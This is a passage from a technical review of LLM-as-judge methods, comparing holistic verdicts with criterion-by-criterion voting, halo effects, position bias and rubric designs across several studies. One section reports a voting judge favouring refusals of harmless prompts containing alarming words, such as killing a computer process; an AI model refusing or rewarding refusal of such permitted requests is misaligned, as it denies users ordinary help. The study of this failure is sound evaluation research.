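| Hard chat | 456 | Mostly, it follows the instruction, and the other answer only appears to |
| Chat | 358 | Mostly, it comes from a much stronger model or has a much higher rating |

In most of these pairs, one quality determines which answer is better. If two programs are identical except for a bug in one, the vote on correctness is the only useful one, and votes on readability or detail can only weaken its effect on the result. A holistic judge that spots the bug can ignore everything else. RewardBench is therefore a hard test for an equal-weight majority, and SESSE's results may not apply to pairs where several qualities matter.

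Lee and colleagues attribute SESSE's losses on code and reasoning to questions that can't capture whether a program runs or a derivation is valid. The holistic judge can work through the code once and base its whole verdict on the result, though it doesn't run the program either.

On the safety pairs, voting produced a large gain and a larger loss. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5% on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. Lee and colleagues explain that explicit questions about refusing separate refusal from general preference. Do-Not-Answer should supply about 46 of the 1,000 test pairs, so the gain is about seven pairs. A developer might get the same benefit by telling the holistic judge that a refusal is the better answer to a dangerous request.

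The loss came on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Accuracy on these prompts was 27.1% lower, in relative terms, than with the holistic judge. The step that selects relevant groups of questions misclassified the prompts as dangerous, so the refusal questions added votes for the answer that refused. The test set should contain about 84 such pairs, so the loss outweighs the gain on Do-Not-Answer. Lee and colleagues blame the same step for most of Flash Lite's six-point deficit. A better selection step might recover much of that deficit, but any rubric with conditional criteria needs a way to determine which ones apply, and a single mistake there can add several wrong votes.

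### Whether similar answers excuse a wrong vote

Lee and colleagues sorted the pairs on which the two methods disagreed into three kinds:

| Kind of disagreement | Flash Lite (105 pairs) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (48 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: the votes split almost evenly | 49% | 29% |
| Decomposition failure: at least 65% of the votes went against the label | 26% | 23% |
| Semantic equivalence: many abstentions, because the answers are very similar | 26% | 48% |

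They argue that semantic equivalence is a property of the benchmark, not a failure of the judge. On this view, nearly half of Gemini's disagreements involve pairs labeled by stylistic preference, and the narrow judges were right not to pick a winner.

However, SESSE picked a winner on every pair counted in its accuracy figure, even if most of the narrow judges answered NA. A pair with twenty NAs, two votes for B and one for A goes to B. If the narrow judges had all declined to choose, the pair would have been a tie and been left out of the figure. When the votes chose the wrong answer and the holistic verdict differed, the holistic verdict was right. If the two answers were equivalent, it would be right only half the time.

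The similarity scores are also weak evidence that the answers are equally good. Gemini's semantically equivalent pairs had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the whole dataset, where 1 means the computed meanings match completely. A program and a copy with one wrong character would score close to 1, although only one of them works, and a third of RewardBench consists of correct code paired with buggy code. It is more plausible that the answers are equally good in the chat pairs, where labels depend more on ratings and on which model wrote the answer.

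This category does show a specific weakness of counting votes. When two answers differ in one small place, most questions don't apply, and a few stray votes decide the result. Requiring a minimum number of votes would turn some of these errors into ties.

### Letting the model weigh its own criterion verdicts

A hybrid judge gives a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict, so the model decides how to weigh the criteria but has to consider each one first. The clearest comparison of this design with the alternatives is in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company T-Tech moved requests, largely in Russian, from over 200 internal applications onto one language model. To measure the model's quality, the team compared its answers with a baseline, using DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the judge and T-Tech's own expert annotators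 as the standard.

For the open-ended tasks, another model wrote a checklist for each request. Some criteria, which the researchers call objective, come from the part of the request that stays the same each time, such as a limit of three sentences. The subjective criteria come from the part that changes, such as whether the summary mentions that a customer's card stopped working abroad. They tested four ways of judging:

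- The plain judge gives one overall verdict without a checklist.
- The criteria-guided judge reads the checklist but still gives only one overall verdict.
- The criterion-only judge marks each answer as passing or failing every criterion, and a fixed rule picks the winner. An answer that fails any objective criterion loses outright. The subjective criteria decide only if neither answer has lost that way.
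- The hybrid judge marks every criterion and then gives an overall verdict in the same reply.

The researchers judged each pair in both orders and averaged three runs. All four methods use one call per order, so the number of calls doesn't explain the differences. The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa. The last column shows the average over both tasks if a developer used one method for everything. In that average, summaries make up two thirds of the pairs, as the study's own averages imply.

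| Method | Summarization | Content generation | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Criteria-guided | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Criterion-only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hybrid | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Using only the criterion verdicts greatly improved agreement on content generation but reduced it on summaries. The hybrid beat the criterion-only judge on both tasks, by 0.09 and 0.05, which suggests that the model weighs the criteria better than the fixed rule does. An equal-weight count might well have done worse than the fixed rule, which is more sensible than a simple majority because it doesn't let many small advantages outweigh a serious failure.

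Tsymboi and colleagues chose the best method for each task, criteria-guided for summaries and hybrid for content generation, and report an average kappa of 0.72. That figure is probably a little high, because they chose the methods using the same annotations they report results on.

The problem with summaries seems to lie in the model's verdicts on individual criteria, because the same checklist and fixed rule worked well with the experts' marks. Each expert marked every criterion and separately gave an overall verdict. When the researchers applied the rule to the experts' marks, the result matched the consensus on the overall verdicts with a kappa of 0.85 for summaries and 0.87 for content generation. With the model's marks, the kappa for summaries was only 0.53. However, the same experts supplied both the marks and the overall verdicts, so an expert who had already decided which summary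 was better may have filled in the checklist to match.

The annotators' marks also show that leaving out criteria that are hard to standardise can reduce agreement. Using only the objective criteria reduced kappa from 0.85 to 0.72 on summaries and from 0.87 to 0.49 on content generation.

For tasks with a right answer, the company found a bigger improvement unrelated to voting. When it gave the judge a human-checked reference answer on classification and information extraction, kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.88.

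### How much the criteria add

A hybrid can beat a plain judge because it applies the criteria one by one, or because the criteria contain useful information that the plain judge lacks. An experiment on code partly separates these two explanations. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) used 3,785 pairs of programs, web pages and games from BigCodeReward, a dataset in which people chose the better of two solutions or called a tie. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can also read screenshots.

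Their method first has the model write criteria for the task. The judge compares the two solutions on each criterion, and a final call chooses a winner based on these verdicts. The researchers rejected a fixed weighted sum because a large difference in correctness may outweigh several small advantages in style.

They also produced written guidance from other pairs in the dataset. A language model compared the human choices with the holistic judge's and summarised what people cared about that the judge tended to miss or overrate. This uses the judge's errors much as SESSE does, but turns them into advice instead of votes. Because they tried the guidance with both kinds of judge, its effect is visible separately:

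| | One overall verdict | Criterion verdicts, then a final judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| With guidance | 64.4% | 66.3% |

Guidance adds about four points in either column, while splitting the judgment adds less than two in either row. In the second row, part of that smaller gain comes from the full method judging each criterion with the answers in both orders and discarding verdicts that change. That step added one point when the researchers introduced it.

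These results suggest that the SESSE comparison understated how well a holistic judge can do. A holistic judge given a short summary of its 1,985 practice errors would have been a fairer baseline and would probably have scored higher than the plain one.

The same experiment is also some evidence against scoring each answer on each criterion and adding up the scores, the approach that follows from Dawes' work. Li and colleagues tried five existing methods that score each solution separately on written criteria. Their accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 55.0%, compared with 60.4% for the plain judge. When Li and colleagues changed the best of the five so that the judge compared the two solutions directly on each criterion and a final judge chose between them, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. Separate scoring preserves the size of a solution's lead, as Dawes' formulas do, but for this model that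 seems to have mattered less than letting the judge see the two solutions side by side.

### Fixed aspects and tailored questions

Criteria can also make a judge worse, even when a model makes the final choice. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 judging procedures on 25 open models, using four datasets in which people had marked the answer that better follows an instruction. Two of the procedures use the same five aspects for every pair: text quality, richness of information, grasp of what the user wants, accuracy, and completeness in following the instruction. In one, the judge analyses each aspect in a separate call, then reads the analyses and decides in a sixth. In the other, the judge goes through all five aspects and decides in a single call.

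In a third procedure, called "metric", the model writes up to three questions about what a good answer to this particular instruction would do, then reads them before giving one overall verdict. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 25 models. LLMBar is a set of instructions with checked answer pairs, and its adversarial part contains pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive. MT-Bench consists of conversations, and InstruSum consists of summaries written to specific requirements.

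| Procedure | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Tailored questions, one verdict | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Five aspects in separate calls, then a verdict | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| Five aspects in one call, then a verdict | 69.6% | 40.8% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 60.8% |

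Analysing the aspects in separate calls gave the best result of all 15 procedures on two datasets, natural LLMBar and MT-Bench. On the adversarial pairs, it scored 11 points lower than the plain judge and did worse than guessing.

One of the adversarial pairs suggests why. The instruction is to name an animal that people commonly keep as a pet. One answer names dogs, and the other lists dogs, cats and fish. The first is better because the user asked for one animal. Both answers are accurate, but the second contains more information, and four of the five aspects have little to do with the number of animals. A judge that has just written several analyses of such aspects may overlook the one difference that matters. A question written for this instruction would probably be whether the answer names exactly one animal.

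Separate aspect calls also scored lower than the plain judge with strong models. With the best model for each dataset, the plain judge averaged 84.8%, tailored questions 85.4% and separate aspect calls 82.0%. On the adversarial pairs, the plain judge scored 83.1% and separate aspect calls 73.0%. A judge that only explained its choice before making it averaged 65.6% over the 25 models, close to the plain judge's 66.2%, so written reasoning was not the main cause of the lower scores.

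The tailored questions helped by less than a point on average, and the T-Tech checklists helped by more. Both studies tailored the criteria to each request and still had the judge give a single verdict. The T-Tech checklists may have helped more partly because a separate, stronger model wrote them, while Liu and colleagues had each judge write its own questions, and many of their 25 judges were small.

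Voting helped a little when the prompts differed but the question stayed the same. A majority vote over five prompts that all asked which answer was better overall averaged 67.3%. A majority vote over nine samples from a single prompt averaged 66.2%, the same as the plain judge.

### The early gains and position bias

Splitting a judgment into separate criteria looked far more promising in 2023. In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) had a model write up to five criteria for each user question. A separate call for each criterion scored both answers from 1 to 5, and a program added up the scores. They ran this with the answers in both orders and counted the pair as a tie unless the same answer won both times.

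The design adds up scores instead of counting votes, but unlike in the separate scoring that failed on code, each call contains both answers. On writing questions from MT-Bench, agreement with human experts rose with all four models:

| Judge | One verdict | Branch-Solve-Merge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 39% | 41% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51% | 56% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 43% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 62% |

LLaMA-2-70B's agreement rose 12 points, but most of that gain didn't require different criteria. When Saha and colleagues sampled the overall verdict as many times as there were criteria and took the majority, agreement reached 52%. Using different criteria added three more points. Scoring all the criteria in a single call gave 43%, no better than the plain judge.

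Much of the improvement seems to have come from reducing position bias. With one verdict, LLaMA-2-70B changed its choice on 51.7% of the writing pairs when the answers swapped places. Under the rule for combining orders, each such change became a tie, which counts as a disagreement unless the human also called a tie. Across the eight subject areas, agreement rose most where these changes fell most:

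| Subject | Agreement, one verdict → Branch-Solve-Merge | Choices that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 46% → 72% | 59.3% → 10.3% |
| Humanities | 46% → 67% | 59.0% → 18.0% |
| Extraction | 40% → 55% | 70.7% → 31.3% |
| Coding | 47% → 61% | 52.3% → 25.7% |
| Writing | 43% → 55% | 51.7% → 17.3% |
| Mathematics | 52% → 64% | 45.7% → 17.7% |
| Reasoning | 47% → 57% | 38.0% → 20.3% |
| Roleplay | 55% → 61% | 29.7% → 11.0% |

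The two improvements correlate at 0.90. With GPT-4, the share of changed choices on writing questions fell from 17.3% to 17.0%, and agreement rose by only three points.

These results don't show a simple relation between a model's ability and its gain. LLaMA-2-7B, the weakest of the four, gained least, but on code, Li and colleagues found the largest improvement in their weakest judge, Kimi-VL-A3B, which rose from 46.5% to 56.9% with guidance it wrote itself. That figure combines the effects of the guidance and the criteria, so the improvement may not have come from splitting the judgment.

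Lukassen and colleagues' tests showed that current judges have much less position bias for extra calls to correct. These judges would therefore probably miss most of the improvement that LLaMA-2-70B got from extra calls in 2023.

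## One criterion per call or the whole rubric in one call

Separate calls reduced position bias in LLaMA-2-70B, but developers usually choose them to keep a judge's assessment of one criterion from influencing its assessment of the next.

### The halo effect

Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, named this influence the halo effect. He studied army officers' ratings of their men and thought the correlations between separate qualities were too high and too even. In one set of ratings, physique correlated with intelligence at 0.31, with leadership at 0.39 and with character at 0.28. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives higher figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets, including 0.51 between intelligence and physique. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or inferior, and that this feeling influenced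 every rating.

A correlation between scores on different criteria doesn't by itself prove a halo effect, because good qualities often occur together. An essay with sound grammar is usually better organised too. The halo effect is the correlation that remains after accounting for this real overlap in quality.

In a language model, a halo can arise in two ways. In a whole-rubric call, the model writes its verdicts one after another, and each becomes part of the input for the next. If it has just explained that answer B is wrong about the boiling point of water, that explanation is still in its context when it judges tone. Separate calls prevent this, but a judge assessing only tone still reads the false claim and may mark the answer down for it.

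Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much separate calls reduce halo. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five skills, with all five in one call. A statistical model then predicted each score from essay quality, judge severity and skill difficulty. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between the parts of the scores that the statistical model left unexplained. When six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Five of the six judges had a lower correlation with separate calls.

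That is a large change for a voting scheme, because five votes would be worth 2.2 independent votes if their errors correlated at 0.31, and 3.0 if they correlated at 0.16. The comparison is only illustrative, since Sunkavalli's figures describe scores on single essays, not errors in judging which of two answers is better. The test was also exploratory, and its judges returned scores without written reasoning. About half of the halo remained with separate calls, as one would expect if part of it comes from reading the essay.

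Human raters may show at least as much halo as models. On two sets of English essays that models and trained raters had scored on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because an earlier comparison across different essays had suggested the opposite and the amount of halo measured depends considerably on the statistical set-up.

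### Asking about one criterion and getting an answer about another

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that judges given only one criterion at a time severely confused it with others. (NLG stands for natural language generation.) They took 1,000 texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and damaged each in 18 ways, each meant to affect one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. For example, in one original summary, Josh wants a tablet and Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. In a damaged version, Brian recommends Apple and warns against Samsung, which makes the summary false but leaves its grammar flawless.

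The judge scored the texts before and after the damage. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell on four criteria:

| Damage to the text | Grammar | No contradiction of the source | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.91 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
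| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The judge took 2.78 points off the grammar scores of false but well-formed texts, not much less than it took off for spelling mistakes. Yet it hardly changed a text's informativeness score when a whole sentence was removed. It seems to have penalised a few kinds of error whatever the criterion. Hu and colleagues tested this by leaving the criterion out of the prompt, and the judge was still sensitive to the same errors.

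Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Detailed definitions of the criteria produced nearly the same scores as bare names, and an instruction to consider only the given criterion improved results slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 detected damage relevant to the criterion more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was worse at ignoring unrelated damage. Human annotators given detailed definitions agreed with the expected effects of the damage in 94.4% of cases, so the criteria themselves were clear enough.

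This kind of confusion doesn't always harm a majority vote. In the example about Mount Everest, a judge that let the false claim affect its votes on explanation and tone would have helped the correct answer win. Confused votes bring the majority closer to a holistic verdict, which defeats the purpose of asking separate questions but may improve the result. They can also make the result worse, since a correct answer with spelling mistakes could lose the vote on accuracy as well as the vote on style.

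These models are several generations old, and newer ones probably keep criteria apart better. Some evidence comes from CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch created for *Autorubric*. It deliberately includes replies that are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a reply that is factually wrong but naturally written. Gemini 3 Flash, judging one criterion per call, matched the labels on factual accuracy 87.0% of the time and reached a weighted kappa of 0.72 on naturalness. A judge relying on one overall impression would have trouble doing well on both. However, a language model wrote the conversations and the labels, so these conflicts may be easier to recognise than real ones.

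### The same rubrics in both modes

Less halo helps a developer only if the verdicts become more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), the largest direct comparison of the two modes. They ran three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 1,021 submissions from seven public benchmarks. Two benchmarks supplied two sets of material each, making nine panels.

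Each submission's rubric had between one and ten criteria, which gave 5,003 combinations of submission and criterion. Each judge assessed every combination twice, once with a separate call for each combination and once with a single call for each submission. The calls that covered a whole submission listed all the criteria first and then the submission, and the judge returned a verdict and an explanation for each criterion. Both runs used the same wording for the criteria and the same order of answer options.

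A verdict counted as accurate if it matched the human label exactly. For yes-or-no criteria the label was the majority of the raters, or a teaching assistant's mark for the chemistry answers. For criteria with ordered levels it was the raters' average, rounded to the nearest level. The table shows how many percentage points each judge gained or lost when it read the whole rubric at once:

| Panel | Submissions | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
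|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry exam answers (RiceChem) | 121 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Chatbot replies about health (HealthBench) | 200 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 258 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 75 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 25 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 90 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Long answers to lay questions (LFQA) | 120 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
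| Replies in chats about a topic (USR) | 72 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Replies in chats between personas (USR) | 60 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Thirteen of the 27 differences favour the whole rubric, eleven favour separate calls and three are exactly zero. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the uncertainty of each difference by resampling the submissions 10,000 times. They call two modes separated if the 95% interval excludes zero, and at parity if the 90% interval lies entirely within five points of zero. By these rules, 16 comparisons were at parity, 7 inconclusive and 4 separated. They chose the five-point margin after the fact, and it is wide for the essays, where Luna was right only 14.1% of the time.

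The four separated differences are Luna's and Gemini's gains on the learner essays, Luna's loss on LFQA and Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2. Among 27 comparisons, one or two would pass a 5% threshold by chance. After correction for this, only the two essay gains remained significant in the main test. Luna's loss on LFQA remained significant in a second test, which counts the submissions on which each mode did better.

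### Why the four clear differences are hard to interpret

The gains on essays seem to come largely from less harsh scoring. Luna scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human labels with separate calls and 1.05 below with the whole rubric in one call. Gemini's average gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.67 levels. DeepSeek became slightly harsher, going from 1.16 to 1.22 levels below, and its accuracy didn't improve. Luna's gain was uneven across criteria, with accuracy rising from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but falling from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

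A change in severity matters much less when a judge compares two answers. If the judge marks both a level too low, it still ranks the better one higher. So this advantage of the whole rubric may not carry over to pairwise judgments.

Both losses are on panels with doubtful labels. On HelpSteer2, a constant guess is right 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the three judges in either mode. On LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer is right 68.1% of the time, while Luna's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.3%. In both datasets, the labels partly reflect something other than the criterion they are supposed to measure. Still, Luna's weighted kappa on LFQA also fell, from 0.51 to 0.39, so its loss there probably isn't just an artifact of scoring by exact match.

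Across all the verdicts pooled together, putting the whole rubric in one call has a small advantage with two judges, 1.5 points for Luna and 1.4 for Gemini, and both intervals exclude zero. But the essays supply 1,548 of the roughly 5,000 verdicts, or 31%. For Luna, the whole rubric's advantage on the essays is 5.9 points, which adds 1.8 points to the pooled figure, more than the entire pooled advantage. Without the essays, the differences are −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and all three intervals include zero. Giving each of the nine panels equal weight produces similar average differences of −0.1 points for Luna, −0.3 for Gemini and +1.0 for DeepSeek.

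### Many changed verdicts, little change in accuracy

Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two modes give the same verdicts. Over all 5,003 combinations, Luna's verdict differed between the modes in 24.3% of cases, Gemini's in 11.6% and DeepSeek's in 22.6%. Some of that is ordinary randomness. To find out how much, Rao and Callison-Burch sent the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the submissions a second time. On these submissions, the changes compare as follows:

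| Judge | Changed between modes | Changed on a plain rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 23.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| Gemini | 10.9% | 7.4% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | 22.4% | 12.1% | 10.3 |

More than half of the changes between modes could therefore come from rerunning the judge. The remaining changes exceed chance for all three judges, so the mode does affect individual verdicts, but the changes for better and for worse roughly cancel out. A developer who switches modes halfway through a project would see some answers marked differently, but the marks would be about as good overall.

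Changes in the models may also explain part of the remainder. The whole-rubric run came eight days after the run with separate calls and used model names that don't specify a fixed version. An update in between could have changed some verdicts or hidden a small difference in accuracy.

A more serious limitation for voting is that Rao and Callison-Burch's test measured the accuracy of each verdict on its own. Votes of the same average accuracy make a worse majority when their errors coincide, as the calculation with straightforward and misleading pairs showed. If whole-rubric calls produce more halo, as Sunkavalli's results suggest, they could make a majority less reliable without lowering the average accuracy of its votes.

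The test gives developers who already use a rubric to mark single answers some reason to doubt that a separate call for each criterion improves accuracy. It can't show whether using a rubric is better than asking for one overall verdict.

### Weaker judges and longer rubrics

Separate calls have a clearer advantage with weaker judges. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two small open models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric. Reading the whole rubric at once reduced accuracy in seven of eight combinations of judge, answer-writing model and subject. This mainly affected the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. With the whole rubric, Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met at every position, especially the early and middle ones, and its explanations more often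 failed to support its verdicts.

The labels in this test came from a majority of three stronger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that majority. People might have labelled some answers differently. If the stronger models also judged one criterion at a time, which was the study's default, their labels may favour judges that do the same.

Zhang and colleagues then used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train other models. Training with whole-rubric verdicts gave the better result in only 6 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. One reason may be that, in all eight settings, whole-rubric judging more often gave every answer in a group the same reward, which teaches the model nothing.

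In older tests on pairs of answers, LLaMA-2-70B and, on average, the 25 open models in *REIFE* also did better with a separate call for each criterion than with one call for all of them, though reduced position bias may explain part of the improvement. Most likely, weak models have trouble applying several criteria at once, while models like Luna and Gemini mostly don't, at least with up to ten criteria.

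Much longer rubrics may be different. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) describes a benchmark for financial reports in which the judge receives around a hundred criteria in one prompt and answers yes or no to each. Its developers ran the same prompts three times on a subset of reports and concluded that the method was practically viable. But a judge can make the same mistakes in every run, and this check doesn't show whether the hundred verdicts match those the judge would give if it received one criterion at a time.

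A failed call also loses more verdicts when it contains the whole rubric. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, DeepSeek lost nine verdicts to nine failed single-criterion calls and 24 verdicts to five failed whole-rubric calls.

### Separate calls as the default in Autorubric

*Autorubric*, the grading framework that Rao and Callison-Burch published in March 2026, sends each criterion in its own call by default. They argue that judging criteria separately reduces halo effects, lets developers measure how reliable the judge is on each criterion, and shows which qualities of a system need work. The last two benefits apply just as well to a whole-rubric call, which also returns a verdict for every criterion, so only the reduction in halo effects is a reason to pay for more calls.

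Rao and Callison-Burch therefore rely on two earlier works. One of them, CheckEval (2025), found that yes-or-no checklists raise agreement. This is mainly evidence about how to phrase the questions, since a judge can answer a checklist in one call or in many. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Autorubric's settings on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. They varied the order of the answer options, the worked examples in the prompt and the number of repeated judgments, but none of these settings isolates the effect of separate calls.

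They kept separate calls as their main mode in September, again citing research on halo effects, including Hu and colleagues' study. But the judges in that study already received one criterion at a time, so it is evidence that halo effects persist with separate calls. CHARM-100 would be a good place to test whether separate calls still help. If they reduce halo in current models, they should help most on replies that are wrong but well written, and scoring the same conversations with the whole rubric in one call would show whether they do.

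## Checklists and claim-by-claim checks against one verdict on a single answer

A judge grading a single answer can again give an overall verdict or build one from separate judgments of criteria, checklist items or claims in the text. Neither method is better in every case, and much of the variation comes from how the labels define a good answer.

### Which text the judge splits into claims

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges compare a candidate answer with a reference answer and call it supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs, with the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions:

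- The candidate-side judge lists the claims in the candidate and checks each one against the reference.
- The reference-side judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- The bidirectional judge does both.
- The holistic judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.

Each design uses one call, and the model gives the final verdict itself. The experiment therefore shows the effect of splitting up a text without vote counting.

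The questions came from three public datasets, 200 from each, and every question had two candidates. One was always an exact copy of the reference. In ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the other candidate answered only half of the possible readings. In QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, it gave the first half of the list. In TruthfulQA it was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. The table shows accuracy on ASQA (Zhang ran only two of the designs with Sonnet 4.6):

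| Design | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 77.8% | 71.5% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 81.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Bidirectional | 90.0% | – | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Reference-side | 97.5% | – | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Checking the candidate's claims was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic verdict, and checking the reference's claims was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. When GPT-4.1 checked the candidate's claims, it did little better than the 50% a judge would score by always replying "supported". It recognised only 16% of the half answers as partial, compared with 87% when it listed the reference's claims.

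One question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the first date. A list of the candidate's claims therefore contains one true claim and doesn't show what is missing, and Opus 4.6 called the answer supported. The same model noticed the missing date both as a holistic judge and as a reference-side judge.

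Only the holistic prompt mentions completeness, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. On a sample of 50 ASQA candidates, a candidate-side prompt that also covered completeness scored 78% with Opus 4.6, no better than the original, while three versions of the holistic prompt scored 88% to 94%.

The judge's reply format seems to matter more. Zhang gave a judge the holistic instructions but had it fill in the candidate-side judge's lists, which have fields for supported and unsupported claims and none for missing points. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% with Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% with GPT-4.1, most of the way down to the candidate-side results of 78% and 58%. These drops are only four and five answers, but they suggest that a judge is more likely to overlook an omission when its reply format has no field for missing points.

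On QAMPARI, the holistic judge was again more accurate than the candidate-side judge, by 1.75 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, the candidate-side judge was more accurate by 0.5 to 3.3 points, significantly so with Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Wrong answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference instead of leaving something out, so a list of their claims contains the error. For example, one candidate says you have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference says it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 labeled this claim unsupported when it checked it separately, but labeled the answer partially supported when it gave a holistic verdict.

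The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites Zhang's work as evidence that fine-grained splitting makes omissions harder to detect. That is true of splitting the candidate, but splitting the reference made them much easier to detect.

### How the label decides the winner

Zhang also labelled 60 of the candidates by hand, 20 from each dataset. These labels matched the original ones on 51 candidates. The other nine were all half answers from ASQA, which Zhang considered supported because they were correct. One gives 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. Its original label is "partially supported" because the reference also covers the amendment's passage by Congress.

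The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct under each set of labels, for the candidate-side, holistic and reference-side judges in that order:

| Judge | Original labels | Zhang's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53 / 55 / 59 | 54 / 52 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 / 50 / 56 | 54 / 53 / 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48 / 50 / 55 | 55 / 53 / 52 |

Under Zhang's labels, the order reverses with all three models, although none of the verdicts changed. As a reference-side judge, Opus 4.6 marked all nine answers as partial, which was right under the original labels but wrong under Zhang's.

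The candidate-side and holistic judges differ by only one or two answers here, which is too few to show which design people would usually agree with. The new labels also came from one person, who may have seen the judges' verdicts first. Regardless of sample size, though, a judge that searches for omissions does well only if the labels penalise them, which explains the reversal. Someone who asks for a ratification date probably doesn't need the rest of the amendment's history, but a doctor who asks for a drug's side effects needs the whole list.

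The reference-side judge can be far too strict when the reference contains more than the user needs. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answered 50 ASQA questions, the three reference-side judges accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. Some of those answers may have been incomplete, so the share of mistaken rejections is unknown.

### Five ways to apply a grading rubric

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, also tested methods that leave the final score to arithmetic. They compared five ways of grading an answer on a numerical scale:

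- **Single rubric:** one call reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.
- **List of items:** a separate call checks each item and returns 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm fits their weights to synthetic answers with known scores.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it.
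- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic answers.

The list of items comes closest to a set of narrow judges with equal weights. Experts had graded all the test material: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to biology questions (BioTAQ) and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA).

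The table shows each judge's average distance from the experts' scores, rescaled so that the four sets are comparable. The first number in each cell is the error with a single rubric, and the second is the error when the score came from parts. Those parts came from criteria decomposition for the essays and harmful requests, and from the list of items for biology and DNA orders.

| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
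|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |
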